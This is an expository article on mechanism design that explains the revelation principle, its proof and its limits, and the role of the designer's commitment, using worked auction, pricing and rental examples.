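# The revelation principle and the commitment assumption: which strategies a modeller may leave out

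## Mechanisms, private information and best replies

Mechanism design is the part of game theory that starts from a desired result and looks for rules that will lead players to bring it about, whereas most game theory starts from a game and works out how people will play it. The designer must choose the rules without knowing everything the players know. A regulator cannot see a firm's true costs, and an auctioneer cannot see what a painting is worth to the people in the room. People who hold such information often gain by misstating it. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* (2007), on the economics prize that Leonid Hurwicz, Eric Maskin and Roger Myerson shared for this theory, gives the examples of insurers who overstate their costs to justify a higher price and well-insured workers who call in sick.

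The revelation principle, the best-known tool in mechanism design, is a theorem that lets the designer consider only rules under which everyone truthfully reports what they know. It relies on commitment, the assumption that the designer will keep to the rules she has announced. Both ideas require a few definitions, which are easiest to explain with the example of a sale.

### A seller who does not know the buyer's value

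Myerson's *Optimal Auction Design* (1981) begins with a seller who has an object and does not know what the prospective buyers would pay for it. In the simplest case there is one buyer. Suppose the object is a piano that the seller values at zero. The buyer knows the most he would pay, v. The seller knows only that v lies between 0 and 1, in thousands of dollars, and thinks every value in that range is equally likely, which is usually written as v being uniform on [0,1].

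If she knew v, she would charge just under it and earn 1/2 on average. Asking him does not help, because he will understate v if he expects the price to rise with his answer. She can instead make a take-it-or-leave-it offer at a price p. He buys when v is at least p, which happens with probability 1 − p, so she earns p(1 − p) on average. This is largest at p = 1/2, where it equals 1/4. She therefore earns half of what she would if she knew v, and half the time the piano goes unsold even though she has no use for it.

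The seller here is the principal, the party who chooses the rules. The buyer is an agent, a party with private information who acts under those rules. His type, in this case v, is everything he privately knows that bears on the outcome. A type can include knowledge about the object as well as personal taste. Myerson distinguishes two reasons a seller may not know what a bidder would pay for a painting. She may not know how much he enjoys looking at it, or he may know something about whether it is an old master or a copy. In the second case, one bidder's information would change what another bidder thinks the painting is worth.

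A mechanism is a set of messages for each agent and a rule that turns the messages sent into an outcome. Hurwicz gave a definition of this kind in 1960. With a posted price, the messages are "yes" and "no", and if the buyer says "yes" he gets the piano and the seller gets p. The seller could also let the buyer name a price and accept anything above a floor, or have both of them write down a price and trade at the midpoint if his is higher. Whichever mechanism she picks, the buyer can usually refuse to take part, so Myerson requires a mechanism to give every type at least zero, the payoff from not taking part.

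### Strategies, best replies and equilibrium

A strategy is a complete plan, with a message for each type the agent might have. It includes types he knows he does not have because the principal and the other agents do not know his type, and to judge what a message means they need to know what every type would have sent. In an employment example in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Games with Incomplete Information*, a worker of high or low ability can work or shirk once a firm has hired him. He has four strategies: always work, always shirk, work only if his ability is high, and work only if it is low, which is still a strategy even though it is a foolish plan for most workers.

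Two agents have types t₁ and t₂, and t denotes the pair. Under strategy s₁, agent 1 sends the message s₁(t₁) when his type is t₁. His payoff when the agents send messages m₁ and m₂ is u₁(m₁, m₂; t). E[ … | t₁] denotes an average over agent 2's possible types, weighted by the probabilities that agent 1 gives them once he knows his own type.

A best reply is a strategy that gives a player the most he can get against the others' strategies. So s₁ is a best reply to s₂ if, for every type t₁ and every message m₁ that he could send instead,

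E[u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂); t) | t₁] ≥ E[u₁(m₁, s₂(t₂); t) | t₁].

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any other whatever the other agents' types are and whatever they do. No averaging comes into it, because the comparison has to hold case by case:

u₁(s₁(t₁), m₂; t) ≥ u₁(m₁, m₂; t) for every t, m₁ and m₂.

A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each is a best reply to the rest. With BR₁(s₂) for the set of agent 1's best replies to s₂, and BR₂(s₁) likewise,

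s₁ ∈ BR₁(s₂) and s₂ ∈ BR₂(s₁).

Calculating these averages requires probabilities. The standard assumption is a common prior: before anyone learns his own type, everyone holds the same probabilities over all the types, and each person then updates them when he learns his own. Brown University's lecture notes *Bayesian Games* (2025) describe this as a strong assumption, and it is, because it implies that two people can disagree only if they have seen different things.

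Dominant strategies are convenient but rare. The standard example is the second-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. William Vickrey's *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders* (1961) recommended this rule for sealed tenders. Bidding one's true value is dominant, so a bidder needs no opinion about his rivals. His bid determines whether he wins but not what he pays. If the piano is worth 0.6 to him and the best rival bid is 0.4, every bid above 0.4 wins it for 0.4. If the best rival bid is 0.7, he can win only by paying more than the piano is worth to him.

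### A first-price auction with two bidders

Under the more familiar rule, the winner pays his own bid, so a bidder's beliefs about his rivals matter a good deal. As Vickrey described, a bidder who wins with a bid equal to his full value gains nothing, while a lower bid would gain him more but be less likely to win.

Let two bidders have values that are independent and uniform on [0,1]. Suppose bidder 2 always bids half his value. Bidder 1 has value v and is considering a bid b. Bidder 2's bid never exceeds 1/2, so there is no point in bidding above 1/2. For b up to 1/2, bidder 1 wins when half of bidder 2's value is below b, that is, when bidder 2's value is below 2b. This has probability 2b. (A tie has probability zero.) Bidder 1 gains v − b if he wins and nothing otherwise, so his expected gain is

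2b(v − b) = v²/2 − 2(b − v/2)².

The squared term lowers the expected payoff unless b = v/2, where it is zero. Bidding half one's value is therefore a best reply to a rival who does the same. The same is true for the rival, so the pair of strategies is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. The following figures are for a bidder with value 0.8.

| Bid | Chance of winning | Gain if he wins | Expected gain |
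|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.30 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Bidding half one's value is a best reply but not a dominant strategy, because against a rival who always bids 0.1, the same bidder should bid slightly above 0.1.

The calculation confirms the guess but does not derive it. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Static Applications with Incomplete Information* does so by assuming that both bidders use the same smooth, increasing bidding function b(v). A short derivation treats a bidder with value v as choosing which type's bid to copy. If he bids as type w would, he wins with probability w, and his expected payoff is w(v − b(w)). In equilibrium his best choice must be w = v, so the derivative with respect to w is zero there. This gives v − b(v) − v·b′(v) = 0, which means that v·b(v) has derivative v. Hence v·b(v) =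 v²/2 plus a constant, which is zero because the left side is zero at v = 0, and so b(v) = v/2. When the values are not uniform, the same steps give a bid equal to the rival's expected value, given that it is lower than one's own. With N bidders and uniform values, Vickrey found that each bids (N − 1)/N of his value, so with ten bidders each would bid only a tenth less than his value.

If we treat a sealed bid as a report of the bidder's value, the auction is a direct mechanism, meaning that each participant's only message is a report of their type. A direct mechanism is incentive compatible if truthful reporting is a best reply for every type when the others are truthful too. The second-price auction is incentive compatible, but the first-price auction is not, since a bidder who truthfully reports a value of 0.8 pays 0.8 if they win and gains nothing.

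### What a principal learns from a message

In the first-price equilibrium, a bid fully reveals the bidder's value. A seller who knows the bidder's strategy can infer a value of 0.8 from a bid of 0.4. Most messages reveal less, and the principal forms a posterior belief, which is the set of probabilities she assigns to the types after seeing the message.

Say a seller thinks that a buyer would pay up to 100 with probability 0.6 and up to 50 with probability 0.4. She asks for 80 and he refuses. Suppose the low type always refuses such a price, and the high type refuses half the time, perhaps hoping for a better offer. Out of 100 buyers like this, 60 are high types and 40 are low. Thirty of the high types refuse, and so do all 40 low types, so 30 of the 70 refusals come from high types. Bayes' rule is this piece of counting in general form, the probability of both things together divided by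 the probability of the thing observed:

P(high | refuses) = P(high and refuses) / P(refuses) = (0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 3/7, or about 0.43.

The refusal makes her prefer a final price of 50 to one of 100. At her original belief of 0.6, asking for 100 would bring in 60 on average, more than the certain 50 from asking for 50. At 0.43, asking for 100 would bring in only about 43.

The posterior depends on the buyer's strategy as well as the message. If both types always refuse (pooling), she cannot tell them apart, and her belief stays at 0.6. If the high type always accepts, a refusal proves that the buyer is the low type. If no type ever refuses, a refusal has probability zero, so the formula divides by zero and the modeller has to supply the belief in some other way.

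### The size of the designer's problem

A seller faces two buyers, each with a value uniform on [0,1]. In the first-price auction, the higher value averages 2/3 and she collects half of it, so she expects 1/3. In the second-price auction she collects the lower value, which also averages 1/3, an equality Vickrey noticed. She does better by adding a floor of 1/2 to the second-price auction, provided the buyers believe she will keep the object if neither reaches the floor. With probability 1/2 exactly one buyer's value is above the floor, and he pays 1/2. With probability 1/4 both values are above it, and she collects the lower one, which then averages 2/3. Her expected revenue is 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12.

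The seller could also charge for entry, run several rounds, pay the losers, or sell chances of winning at different prices. To be sure she had found the best scheme, she would apparently have to examine every set of messages, every rule from messages to outcomes, and every strategy in each resulting game.

The number of strategies grows quickly with the number of types and messages. If an agent has 3 types and the mechanism has 4 messages, a strategy picks one of the 4 messages for each type, so there are 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 strategies. With 10 types and 10 messages there are ten billion. If two agents have 64 strategies each, there are 4,096 pairs to test for equilibrium. These counts include only pure strategies, which assign one definite message to each type. An agent may also randomise among messages in infinitely many ways.

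The number of possible mechanisms also grows with the number of messages. If the possible outcomes are no sale and a sale at one of ten prices, the seller can attach any of 11 outcomes to each of the 4 messages, which gives 11⁴ = 14,641 mechanisms. A single buyer with three possible values has 64 strategies in each, so there are 937,024 combinations of a mechanism and a strategy. A fifth message raises the number of mechanisms to 161,051 and the number of strategies in each to 125, and the seller could use more than five messages.

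A single mechanism can also lead to more than one prediction. Suppose that, in the earlier scheme where buyer and seller each write down a price and trade halfway between, the seller also has a private value, and both values are uniform on [0,1]. In one equilibrium, derived in MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, the buyer offers two thirds of his value plus 1/12 and the seller asks two thirds of hers plus 1/4. They trade only when his value exceeds hers by at least 1/4. The same game has another equilibrium for every price X between 0 and 1, in which each side names X if willing to trade at it and otherwise names a number that rules trade out.

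The revelation principle made the design problem manageable for Myerson. He conceded that the problem might seem "quite unmanageable", since the strategy spaces a seller may use can be of any size or complexity.

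## The revelation principle and why it holds

The revelation principle removes most of this difficulty. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is a direct mechanism in which truthful reporting is an equilibrium and every combination of types leads to the same outcome as in the original equilibrium. A principal who wants to know the best she can achieve therefore needs to examine only incentive-compatible direct mechanisms.

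To see why the principle holds, suppose a bidder sends a clerk to a first-price auction. He tells the clerk what the object is worth to him, and the clerk, who knows his strategy, bids half of that. The bidder has no reason to mislead the clerk, who will bid exactly what he would have bid himself. Now suppose the clerk works for the seller and follows the same instructions. The bidder still has no reason to lie, so he tells the seller his true value.

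### Statement and proof

Suppose that two agents face a mechanism in which the messages m₁ and m₂ lead to the outcome g(m₁, m₂), and that s₁ and s₂ are dominant strategies. In its dominant-strategy form, the principle is that some direct mechanism gives the same outcome for every pair of types and makes truth a dominant strategy. Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979), in *The Implementation of Social Choice Rules*, proved it by constructing the mechanism. If the agents report types r₁ and r₂, which may or may not be true, the principal chooses the outcome

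h(r₁, r₂) = g(s₁(r₁), s₂(r₂)).

The designer takes each report, works out the message an agent of that type would have sent, and applies the old rule to those messages. If both reports are true, the result is g(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂)), the same outcome as under the old rule.

It remains to check that agent 1 cannot gain by lying. Because s₁ was dominant in the old mechanism, sending s₁(t₁) was at least as good as sending any other message, whatever agent 2 sent. So it was at least as good as sending s₁(r₁) when agent 2 sent s₂(r₂):

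u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(r₂); t) ≥ u₁(s₁(r₁), s₂(r₂); t).

The left side is agent 1's payoff in the new mechanism if he tells the truth and agent 2 reports r₂. The right side is his payoff if he reports r₁ instead. Telling the truth is therefore at least as good for him as any lie, whatever agent 2 reports. This holds because each lie in the new mechanism has the same effect as some deviation in the old one, and none of those deviations made him better off.

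The Bayesian form starts from a Bayesian Nash equilibrium instead, and the construction of h is the same. Because s₁ is a best reply to s₂, agent 1 does not gain on average by sending any other message, including s₁(r₁):

E[u₁(s₁(t₁), s₂(t₂); t) | t₁] ≥ E[u₁(s₁(r₁), s₂(t₂); t) | t₁].

Both sides of the inequality are now agent 1's payoffs in the new mechanism when agent 2 is truthful. The left side is his payoff from telling the truth, and the right side is his payoff from reporting r₁. So truth-telling is a best reply to truth-telling. The same argument works with more agents. If an agent randomised among messages in the old equilibrium, the principal randomises for him with the same probabilities.

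The converse holds because an incentive-compatible direct mechanism is itself a mechanism. The outcomes a principal can reach in some equilibrium of some mechanism are therefore exactly those she can reach with truthful reports.

Dasgupta and colleagues showed that truth-telling is a Bayesian equilibrium for all possible beliefs only if it is also a dominant strategy. If it were not dominant, some agent would do better by lying when the other agents had some particular types, and would expect to gain from lying if he were certain that he faced those types.

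### Who proved what

Leonid Hurwicz introduced incentive compatibility in 1972. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2007) credits the first version of the revelation principle to the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who was working on voting. In *Manipulation of Voting Schemes* (1973), Gibbard proved that every nontrivial voting system that leaves nothing to chance is open to strategic voting, in which people misstate their preferences to get a result they like better. He derived this from a more general theorem about rules that allow any kind of message: only trivial rules give every player a dominant strategy whatever his preferences. Dasgupta and colleagues pointed out that searching for dominant strategies in effect means searching for direct mechanisms, even if arbitrary messages are allowed.

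Several people then found the Bayesian form independently. In *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, Myerson (2007) lists work by Bengt Holmström (1977); Robert Rosenthal (1978); Dasgupta, Hammond and Maskin (1979); himself (1979); and Milton Harris and Robert Townsend (1981). He adds that they all built on Gibbard and on Robert Aumann's work of 1974. Myerson's working paper *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977) circulated two years before the journal version. In 1982 he extended the principle to agents whose actions nobody else can observe.

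### The first-price auction as a direct mechanism

In the first-price auction with two bidders and values uniform on [0,1], each bidder bids half his value. To convert this auction into a direct mechanism, the seller asks for values instead of bids, gives the object to whoever reports the higher value, and charges the winner half his report.

If a bidder with value v reports w and his rival is truthful, he wins with probability w and pays w/2, so he expects

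w(v − w/2) = v²/2 − (v − w)²/2.

This is largest when w = v. A bidder with value 0.8 expects 0.32 if he reports truthfully. If he reports 0.4, he wins with probability 0.4 and gains 0.6 when he wins, so he expects 0.24, the same as from a bid of 0.2 in the original auction. Reporting 1 corresponds to a bid of 0.5 and gives him 0.30. No report corresponds to a bid of 0.8, because no type would have made that bid. The conversion therefore removes some of the old deviations, and it adds no new ones.

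The seller still expects 1/3, but she now has to know that half is the right fraction to charge, whereas in the original auction she only had to compare two numbers. The right fraction depends on the number of bidders and on their beliefs. With ten bidders, the winner would have to pay nine tenths of his report.

### Agents who also take hidden actions

Sometimes the outcome depends on what agents do as well as on what they know, and the principal may be unable to see how hard a manager works or how carefully an insured driver drives. In Myerson's extension of the principle to such cases, each agent confidentially reports his type to the principal, or to a mediator acting for her, who then confidentially recommends an action to each agent. A plan is incentive compatible if it is an equilibrium for all agents to report honestly and then do as recommended.

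As before, the mediator takes the reports, works out the messages that these types would have sent, and runs the old mechanism on them. She then works out what each agent would have done with whatever the old mechanism told him, including any disobedience, and recommends that action to him. As Myerson put it, in an equilibrium "nobody can gain by lying to himself or disobeying his own optimal strategy." Keeping each recommendation private also matters, because an agent who hears only his own recommended action learns no more about the others than he would have in the old mechanism, and so has no new reason to disobey.

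A modeller has to check honesty and obedience together. Suppose an employer hires a worker whose ability she does not know and whose effort she cannot see. The project succeeds with probability 3/4 if he works hard and 1/2 if he does not. Working hard costs an able worker 10 and a less able one 30, and the employer wants only an able worker to work hard. If he reports that he is able, she recommends hard work and pays him w, plus a bonus of 40 if the project succeeds. If he reports that he is less able, she recommends low effort and pays him a flat wage.

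An able worker who is honest and obedient expects w + 30 − 10 = w + 20. He also expects w + 20 if he takes it easy, so the bonus is just large enough. A less able worker who claims to be able expects w + 30 − 30 = w if he follows the recommendation and w + 20 if he takes it easy. A flat wage of w would keep him honest if he could only lie and then follow the recommendation, but because he can also lie and take it easy, the flat wage has to be w + 20. This is also the highest it can be without tempting the able worker to claim it.

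### What the seller now has to solve

The principle turns the seller's search into a maximisation problem. She chooses an outcome for each combination of types, subject to two kinds of inequality. The incentive constraints require that no type gain by reporting another type. The participation constraints require that no type do better by staying away. Strategies no longer appear in the problem, because she only has to consider truthful reporting.

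Lecture notes from Aalto University describe a monopolist who chooses the quality of the good she sells. A buyer of type 3 values a good of quality q at 3q, and a buyer of type 1 values it at q. Producing quality q costs q²/2. Suppose one buyer in five is of type 3.

If the seller could see the buyer's type, she would raise quality until the last unit cost as much as it was worth to him. She would sell quality 3 to the high type for 9 and quality 1 to the low type for 1, earning 4.5 and 0.5 after costs, an average of 1.3. She cannot earn this by putting both offers on a menu, because the high type would buy the low type's good, which gives him a gain of 3 − 1 = 2, while the good made for him gives him none.

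By the revelation principle, she needs to find only a quality and a price for each reported type, q₃ and p₃ for the high type and q₁ and p₁ for the low type. The constraints are

- 3q₃ − p₃ ≥ 3q₁ − p₁ (the high type does not claim to be low),
- q₁ − p₁ ≥ q₃ − p₃ (the low type does not claim to be high),
- 3q₃ − p₃ ≥ 0 and q₁ − p₁ ≥ 0 (both are willing to buy).

The high type's participation constraint is redundant, since he can always claim to be low and gets at least as much from the low type's good as the low type does. If the low type had anything to spare, the seller could raise both prices by the same amount without affecting the incentive constraints, so p₁ = q₁. If the high type strictly preferred his own offer, she could raise p₃, so the first constraint must hold with equality, which gives p₃ = 3q₃ − 2q₁. The low type's incentive constraint then reduces to q₃ ≥ q₁. Her average profit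 is

(1/5)(3q₃ − 2q₁ − q₃²/2) + (4/5)(q₁ − q₁²/2).

The best q₃ is 3, as before. The terms in q₁ add up to 0.4q₁ − 0.4q₁², which is largest at q₁ = 1/2. The high type therefore pays 8 for quality 3, and the low type pays 1/2 for quality 1/2.

| Offer | High type | Low type | Average profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller sees the type | quality 3 for 9 | quality 1 for 1 | 1.3 |
| Sell to the high type only | quality 3 for 9 | nothing | 0.9 |
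| Same qualities, discount for the high type | quality 3 for 7 | quality 1 for 1 | 0.9 |
| Best incentive-compatible menu | quality 3 for 8 | quality 1/2 for 1/2 | 1.0 |

The seller makes the cheap version worse than it needs to be because each unit of quality she gives the low type forces her to cut the high type's price by 2. If a third or more of the buyers were high types, she would do best to sell the low type nothing.

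No other scheme can earn her more than 1.0 on average. She could haggle, sell in several rounds or charge the buyer to see the catalogue, but every equilibrium of every such game would correspond to a menu that satisfies these constraints. Random quality would not help either, because the buyer cares only about average quality, and varying quality costs more to produce than constant quality with the same average.

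### Two traders and a mediator

The same method can show that no set of rules can achieve a goal. In an example of Myerson's, a seller values an object at either 0 or 80, and a buyer values it at either 100 or 20. Each trader thinks the other's two values are equally likely. Both could gain from a trade unless the values are 80 and 20. A mediator might propose a price halfway between the reported values whenever the reports imply a gain from trade. A seller whose value is 0 expects 30 if he reports it honestly, since the price is equally likely to be 10 or 50. If he claims that his value is 80, he sells for 90 half the time and expects 45, so honesty is not an equilibrium.

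Myerson then considered plans that treat the two sides alike. Call a trader eager if his value is 0 as the seller or 100 as the buyer. Two eager traders trade at 50. If only one is eager, they trade with probability q, and the eager one gains y. The other has at most 20 to give up, so his participation constraint is y ≤ 20. For an eager trader to admit that he is eager,

½qy + ½·50 ≥ ½q(100 − y), or q ≤ 25/(50 − y).

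Trading every time (q = 1) requires y to be at least 25, but y cannot exceed 20. The mediator can therefore achieve at most q = 5/6, and a trade that would have benefited both fails with probability 1/12. Considering only symmetric plans does not change this result, because averaging any plan with its mirror image preserves all the constraints. So no market, arbitrator or bargaining procedure can make these two trade whenever both would gain, as long as each may refuse.

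The plan also depends on each trader reporting without knowing the other's report. If an eager seller learned that the buyer had reported being eager, he would get 50 by being honest, but lying would get him 80 with probability 5/6, or about 67 on average.

### Optimal auctions

In his 1981 auction paper, Myerson applied the principle to a seller who faces any number of bidders. For two bidders with values uniform on [0,1], the reasoning runs as follows. Let Q(v) be the probability that a bidder with value v wins, given that the other bidder is truthful, and let U(v) be his expected gain. If he reports w, he gets what type w gets, plus an extra v − w whenever he wins. The incentive constraint is therefore

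U(v) ≥ U(w) + (v − w)Q(w) for every v and w.

Applying this in both directions to two nearby values shows that U rises at the rate Q(v), so U(v) = U(0) + ∫₀ᵛ Q(x) dx. The bidder's expected payment is vQ(v) − U(v). Averaged over all values of v, it comes to

∫₀¹ (2v − 1)Q(v) dv − U(0).

The seller sets U(0) to zero, the least that the participation constraint allows. Her expected revenue is then the average of 2v − 1, where v is the winning bidder's value, counting zero when she keeps the object. She maximizes this by selling to the bidder with the higher value if that value is at least 1/2, and otherwise keeping the object. A second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2 does this, so its expected revenue of 5/12 is the most any auction can raise.

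For other distributions, 2v − 1 becomes v − (1 − F(v))/f(v), where F(v) is the probability of a value below v and f is the density. If this expression rises with v, the seller should sell to the bidder for whom it is highest, as long as it exceeds her own value for the object. That bidder may not be the one who values the object most. Suppose one bidder's value is uniform on [0,1] and another's is uniform on [0,2], so the expressions are 2v − 1 and 2v − 2. If the first bidder's value is 0.8 and the second's is 1.2, the seller should sell to the first, because 0.6 is more than 0.4. Myerson explained that handicapping the stronger bidder in this way discourages him from understating a high value.

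### What does not follow from the principle

The revelation principle does not imply that people tell the truth in real mechanisms. Bidders in first-price auctions bid less than their values, and the principle gives them no reason to stop. It also does not let the principal get honest reports for free. Suppose a regulator reimburses whatever cost a firm reports, up to 100, and cannot check the report. Every firm reports 100. In the equivalent direct mechanism, she pays 100 whatever the firm reports, so the firm gains nothing by lying, but she saves no money.

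Direct mechanisms are also often impractical. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that researchers do not intend them as descriptions of real institutions. A researcher finds the best direct mechanism and then "translates back" to something more familiar, such as the second-price auction with a floor. To run a direct mechanism literally, the principal may need to know the agents' beliefs to compute their strategies in the original mechanism. Agents may also have to reveal more. At a posted price, a buyer says only yes or no, but in the direct version he tells the seller the most he would pay.

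Truth need not be the only equilibrium of the direct mechanism either, and some of the others may have no counterpart in the original.

### The premises

The proof rests on five assumptions.

- The principal is bound to the mechanism, even after the reports have told her the agents' types.
- Messages cost nothing, and every type can send every message.
- There is only one principal.
- Agents choose best replies, given beliefs about each other's types that the principal knows.
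- If the mechanism has several equilibria, the agents play the one the principal wants.

A large literature studies the first. Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, explain that an agent may misreport if the principal is free to react to what she learns. In the quality example, a buyer who chooses the worse version reveals that he is the low type, and the seller would then like to offer him a better one.

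The principle depends on how agents make decisions. Dasgupta and colleagues considered agents who choose the message whose worst possible outcome is best for them. If an agent has more than one such message, there may be no equivalent direct mechanism. They also noted that the Bayesian proof can fail if agents' beliefs are about each other's messages rather than types, because those beliefs may change when the principal changes the game.

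In the proof, the principal sends the old message on the agent's behalf, and this step fails when messages are restricted. Suppose that job applicants have grades of 1, 2 or 3, that each can exaggerate by at most one grade, and that an employer wants to hire those with a 2 or a 3. She can do so by hiring everyone who claims a 3, since applicants with a 2 can claim it and those with a 1 cannot. No truthful mechanism achieves this, because she would have to hire people who claim a 2, and those with a 1 would claim it. In the converted mechanism, an applicant with a 1 who claims a 2 would in effect have the employer claim a 3 for him, which he could not have done himself. Lipman (2023), in *Hotelling Lectures*, traces models in which the agent's evidence determines which types he can imitate to a 1986 paper by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont. He also gives a condition that restores a version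 of the principle, which is that each type must be able to present all his evidence at once. The grades violate this condition if nobody can understate a grade. An applicant with a 2 can then show that he is not a 1 by claiming a 3, or that he is not a 3 by claiming a 2, but he cannot make both claims.

Costly messages cause a similar problem. Suppose an exam costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 3, and an employer pays 2 more to anyone who has passed it. Only the able worker takes the exam. If the employer replaces it with a free question about ability, both workers will say they are able. The employer can restore the principle only if she can make the exam part of the outcome, by requiring it of anyone who reports being able.

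With several principals, an agent's message to one of them may depend on what the others are offering. A shop that promises to match any rival's price relies on customers to report that price. If it asked customers only how much they valued the product, it could not respond to a rival's price cut, and the rival might then find the cut worthwhile. An agent may therefore need to report the other principals' mechanisms along with his type. But those mechanisms may depend on reports about other mechanisms, which leads to an infinite regress. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters dealt with this in 1999 by constructing a "universal" set of mechanisms rich enough to describe one another.

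*Keeping the Agents in the Dark* (Attar, Campioni and colleagues, 2025) shows that even this set is too small if principals can privately tell different agents different things about how their mechanisms work. An auctioneer might, for example, disclose her reserve price to only some bidders. In one of the paper's examples, two principals have directly opposed interests. One tells a single agent how her decision will depend on the reports she receives, which aligns his interests with hers. He then no longer joins the other agents in a scheme that would have held her to her lowest possible payoff. In another example, each agent receives a signal that means nothing on its own but reveals a principal's decision when combined with the other agents' signals. The agents pass their signals to a second principal, who can then coordinate her decision with the first principal's, and no agent learns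 enough to make him misreport.

Every principal in this model is fully committed to her own mechanism, so a lack of commitment does not explain the failure. Attar and colleagues proved a replacement for the principle that applies when there are at least two agents. Each principal asks every agent for his extended type, which consists of his original type and the signals he has received from the other principals, and in equilibrium the agents report it truthfully. Further rounds of communication add no equilibrium outcomes.

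## What it means for a principal to commit

Full commitment means that the principal is bound to the mechanism she announces, whatever she later learns or comes to prefer. Doval and Skreta say that modellers often assume it for technical convenience. Hancart (2025), in *The (No) Value of Commitment*, calls it a strong assumption that is sometimes hard to justify.

Commitment involves several promises. Suppose a regulator asks a bus company what its costs are and pays it according to a rule based on its answer. If she is fully committed, she pays what the rule prescribes, even when the answer shows that the company would have run the buses for less. She also keeps to the terms she promised for later years. She uses the answer only for purposes she announced in advance, so she does not use it against the company in decisions that the contract leaves out, such as whether to license a competitor.

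A principal may be able to keep some of these promises and not others. In Doval and Skreta's model, she can commit to this period's mechanism but not to the next one. They also point to work on designers who cannot keep even to the current rules, such as an auctioneer who could invent a rival bid to raise the price. Committing to future rules is often harder. Laffont and Tirole (1988) note in *The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* that a government cannot bind its successors. Private contracts have gaps because they are costly to write and nobody can foresee every contingency. Someone then has discretion over what the contract leaves out, and can use what others have revealed. For example, if a worker does well at his present task, his employer may expect more of him at a new one that nobody could have described when he signed.

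Laffont and Tirole studied a regulator who deals twice with a firm whose efficiency does not change. If she can commit, she does best to offer the same scheme both times, ignoring in the second period what she learned in the first. If she were going to use that information, the firm would foresee it and, from the start, either hide its efficiency or demand payment for revealing it.

### Renting the same good twice

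A seller rents out a cottage in each of two summers. The buyer values each stay at 3 with probability 0.8 and at 1 with probability 0.2, and his value is the same in both summers. The seller has no costs, and neither side discounts the future.

For a single summer, a price of 3 earns 2.4 on average and a price of 1 earns 1. If the seller can commit, she charges 3 in both summers and earns 4.8. The revelation principle confirms that she cannot do better. Let H and L be the average number of summers that the high and low types get the cottage. As in the quality example, the low type pays his full value, and the high type pays his full value less the gain of 2L he could get by claiming to be low. The seller earns

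0.8(3H − 2L) + 0.2L = 2.4H − 1.4L,

which is largest when H = 2 and L = 0.

She can earn 4.8 only if she keeps the price at 3 in the second summer, even for a buyer who refused it in the first. Such a buyer must be the low type, and she could rent to him by cutting the price to 1. If high types went on paying 3, the cut would raise her total to 5. But a high type who expects the cut will refuse too, because he gains 2 by waiting for the lower price and nothing by paying 3 twice.

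Now suppose she cannot commit to the second price and wants the buyer to report his type truthfully in the first summer. After a report of "high" she will charge 3 in the second summer, and after a report of "low" she will charge 1. A high type therefore gains 2 in the second summer by lying, so telling the truth must leave him at least 2 better off than lying in the first. This is possible only if a buyer who reports "high" gets the cottage for 1 and a buyer who reports "low" does not get it at all. If the buyer got the cottage after either report, she would have to charge 2 less after a report of "high". The low type would then claim to be high, take the discount and stay away the next summer.

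At a price of 1 the low type is indifferent, so we can suppose he stays away. The seller earns 0.8 in the first summer. In the second summer she knows the buyer's type and earns 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 1 = 2.6, so her total is 3.4.

She could instead charge 1 in the first summer and rent to either type. She then learns nothing, still believes the buyer is a high type with probability 0.8, and charges 3 in the second summer. This also earns 3.4.

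| | First summer | Second summer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commits to a price of 3 in both | 2.4 | 2.4 | 4.8 |
| Cannot commit, buyer reveals his type | 0.8 | 2.6 | 3.4 |
| Cannot commit, everyone rents at 1 first | 1.0 | 2.4 | 3.4 |

Without commitment, the principal can do better than 3.4, but not reach 4.8, if a high type reveals his type only some of the time. Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, found that under the best mechanism for such a principal, telling the truth is one of the agent's best replies, but he may not always choose it.

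### The step in the proof that needs commitment

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare call commitment the key to the revelation principle, because the principal has to promise to treat the agent's report exactly as the original mechanism would have treated his message.

The cottage example shows what happens if the seller cannot commit. Suppose everyone rents at 1 in the first summer and faces a price of 3 in the second. In the direct version, the seller asks the buyer's type, rents to him at 1 whatever he answers, and charges 3 the next summer. If she is bound to this, he gains nothing by lying. If she is not, she will cut the second price to 1 after a report of "low". A high type will then lie, because reporting "low" gains him 2 in each summer, or 4 in all, while being honest gains him only 2 in all.

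The old arrangement was an equilibrium because the seller learned nothing from it, but a truthful report gives her the information she lacked. The proof of the revelation principle compares the outcomes that the old rule assigns to different messages. If the seller is free to respond to the report, she instead chooses the outcome she likes best, assuming the report is true, and the old equilibrium does not guarantee that the agent will still prefer to report truthfully.

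Some mechanisms already reveal as much as their direct versions would. In a first-price auction, for example, the seller can infer the bidders' values from their bids. She therefore needs to commit even in the original auction, because after seeing the bids she would like to reject the winning one and ask for slightly less than that bidder's value.

### Why the power to commit cannot hurt

Write α for the principal's mechanism, σ for the agent's strategy, and v(α, σ) for her payoff. If she can commit, she may choose any α, and σ must be a best reply to it. If she cannot, σ must still be a best reply to α, but α must also be a best reply to σ:

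v(α, σ) ≥ v(α′, σ) for every α′.

Any equilibrium outcome the principal could reach without commitment is still available to her with it, because she can commit to what she would have done anyway. The value of commitment, which is her best payoff with it minus her best equilibrium payoff without it, is therefore never negative. It is zero in some problems, and Hancart gives a condition under which this happens.

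The argument assumes that when the agent has several best replies, he chooses the one the principal prefers, and that she can commit to a random choice. Suppose a customs officer can watch one of two roads and a smuggler knows her plan before he sets out. If she commits to one road, he takes the other and she never catches him. If she commits to tossing a coin, she catches him half the time, as often as if she had announced nothing.

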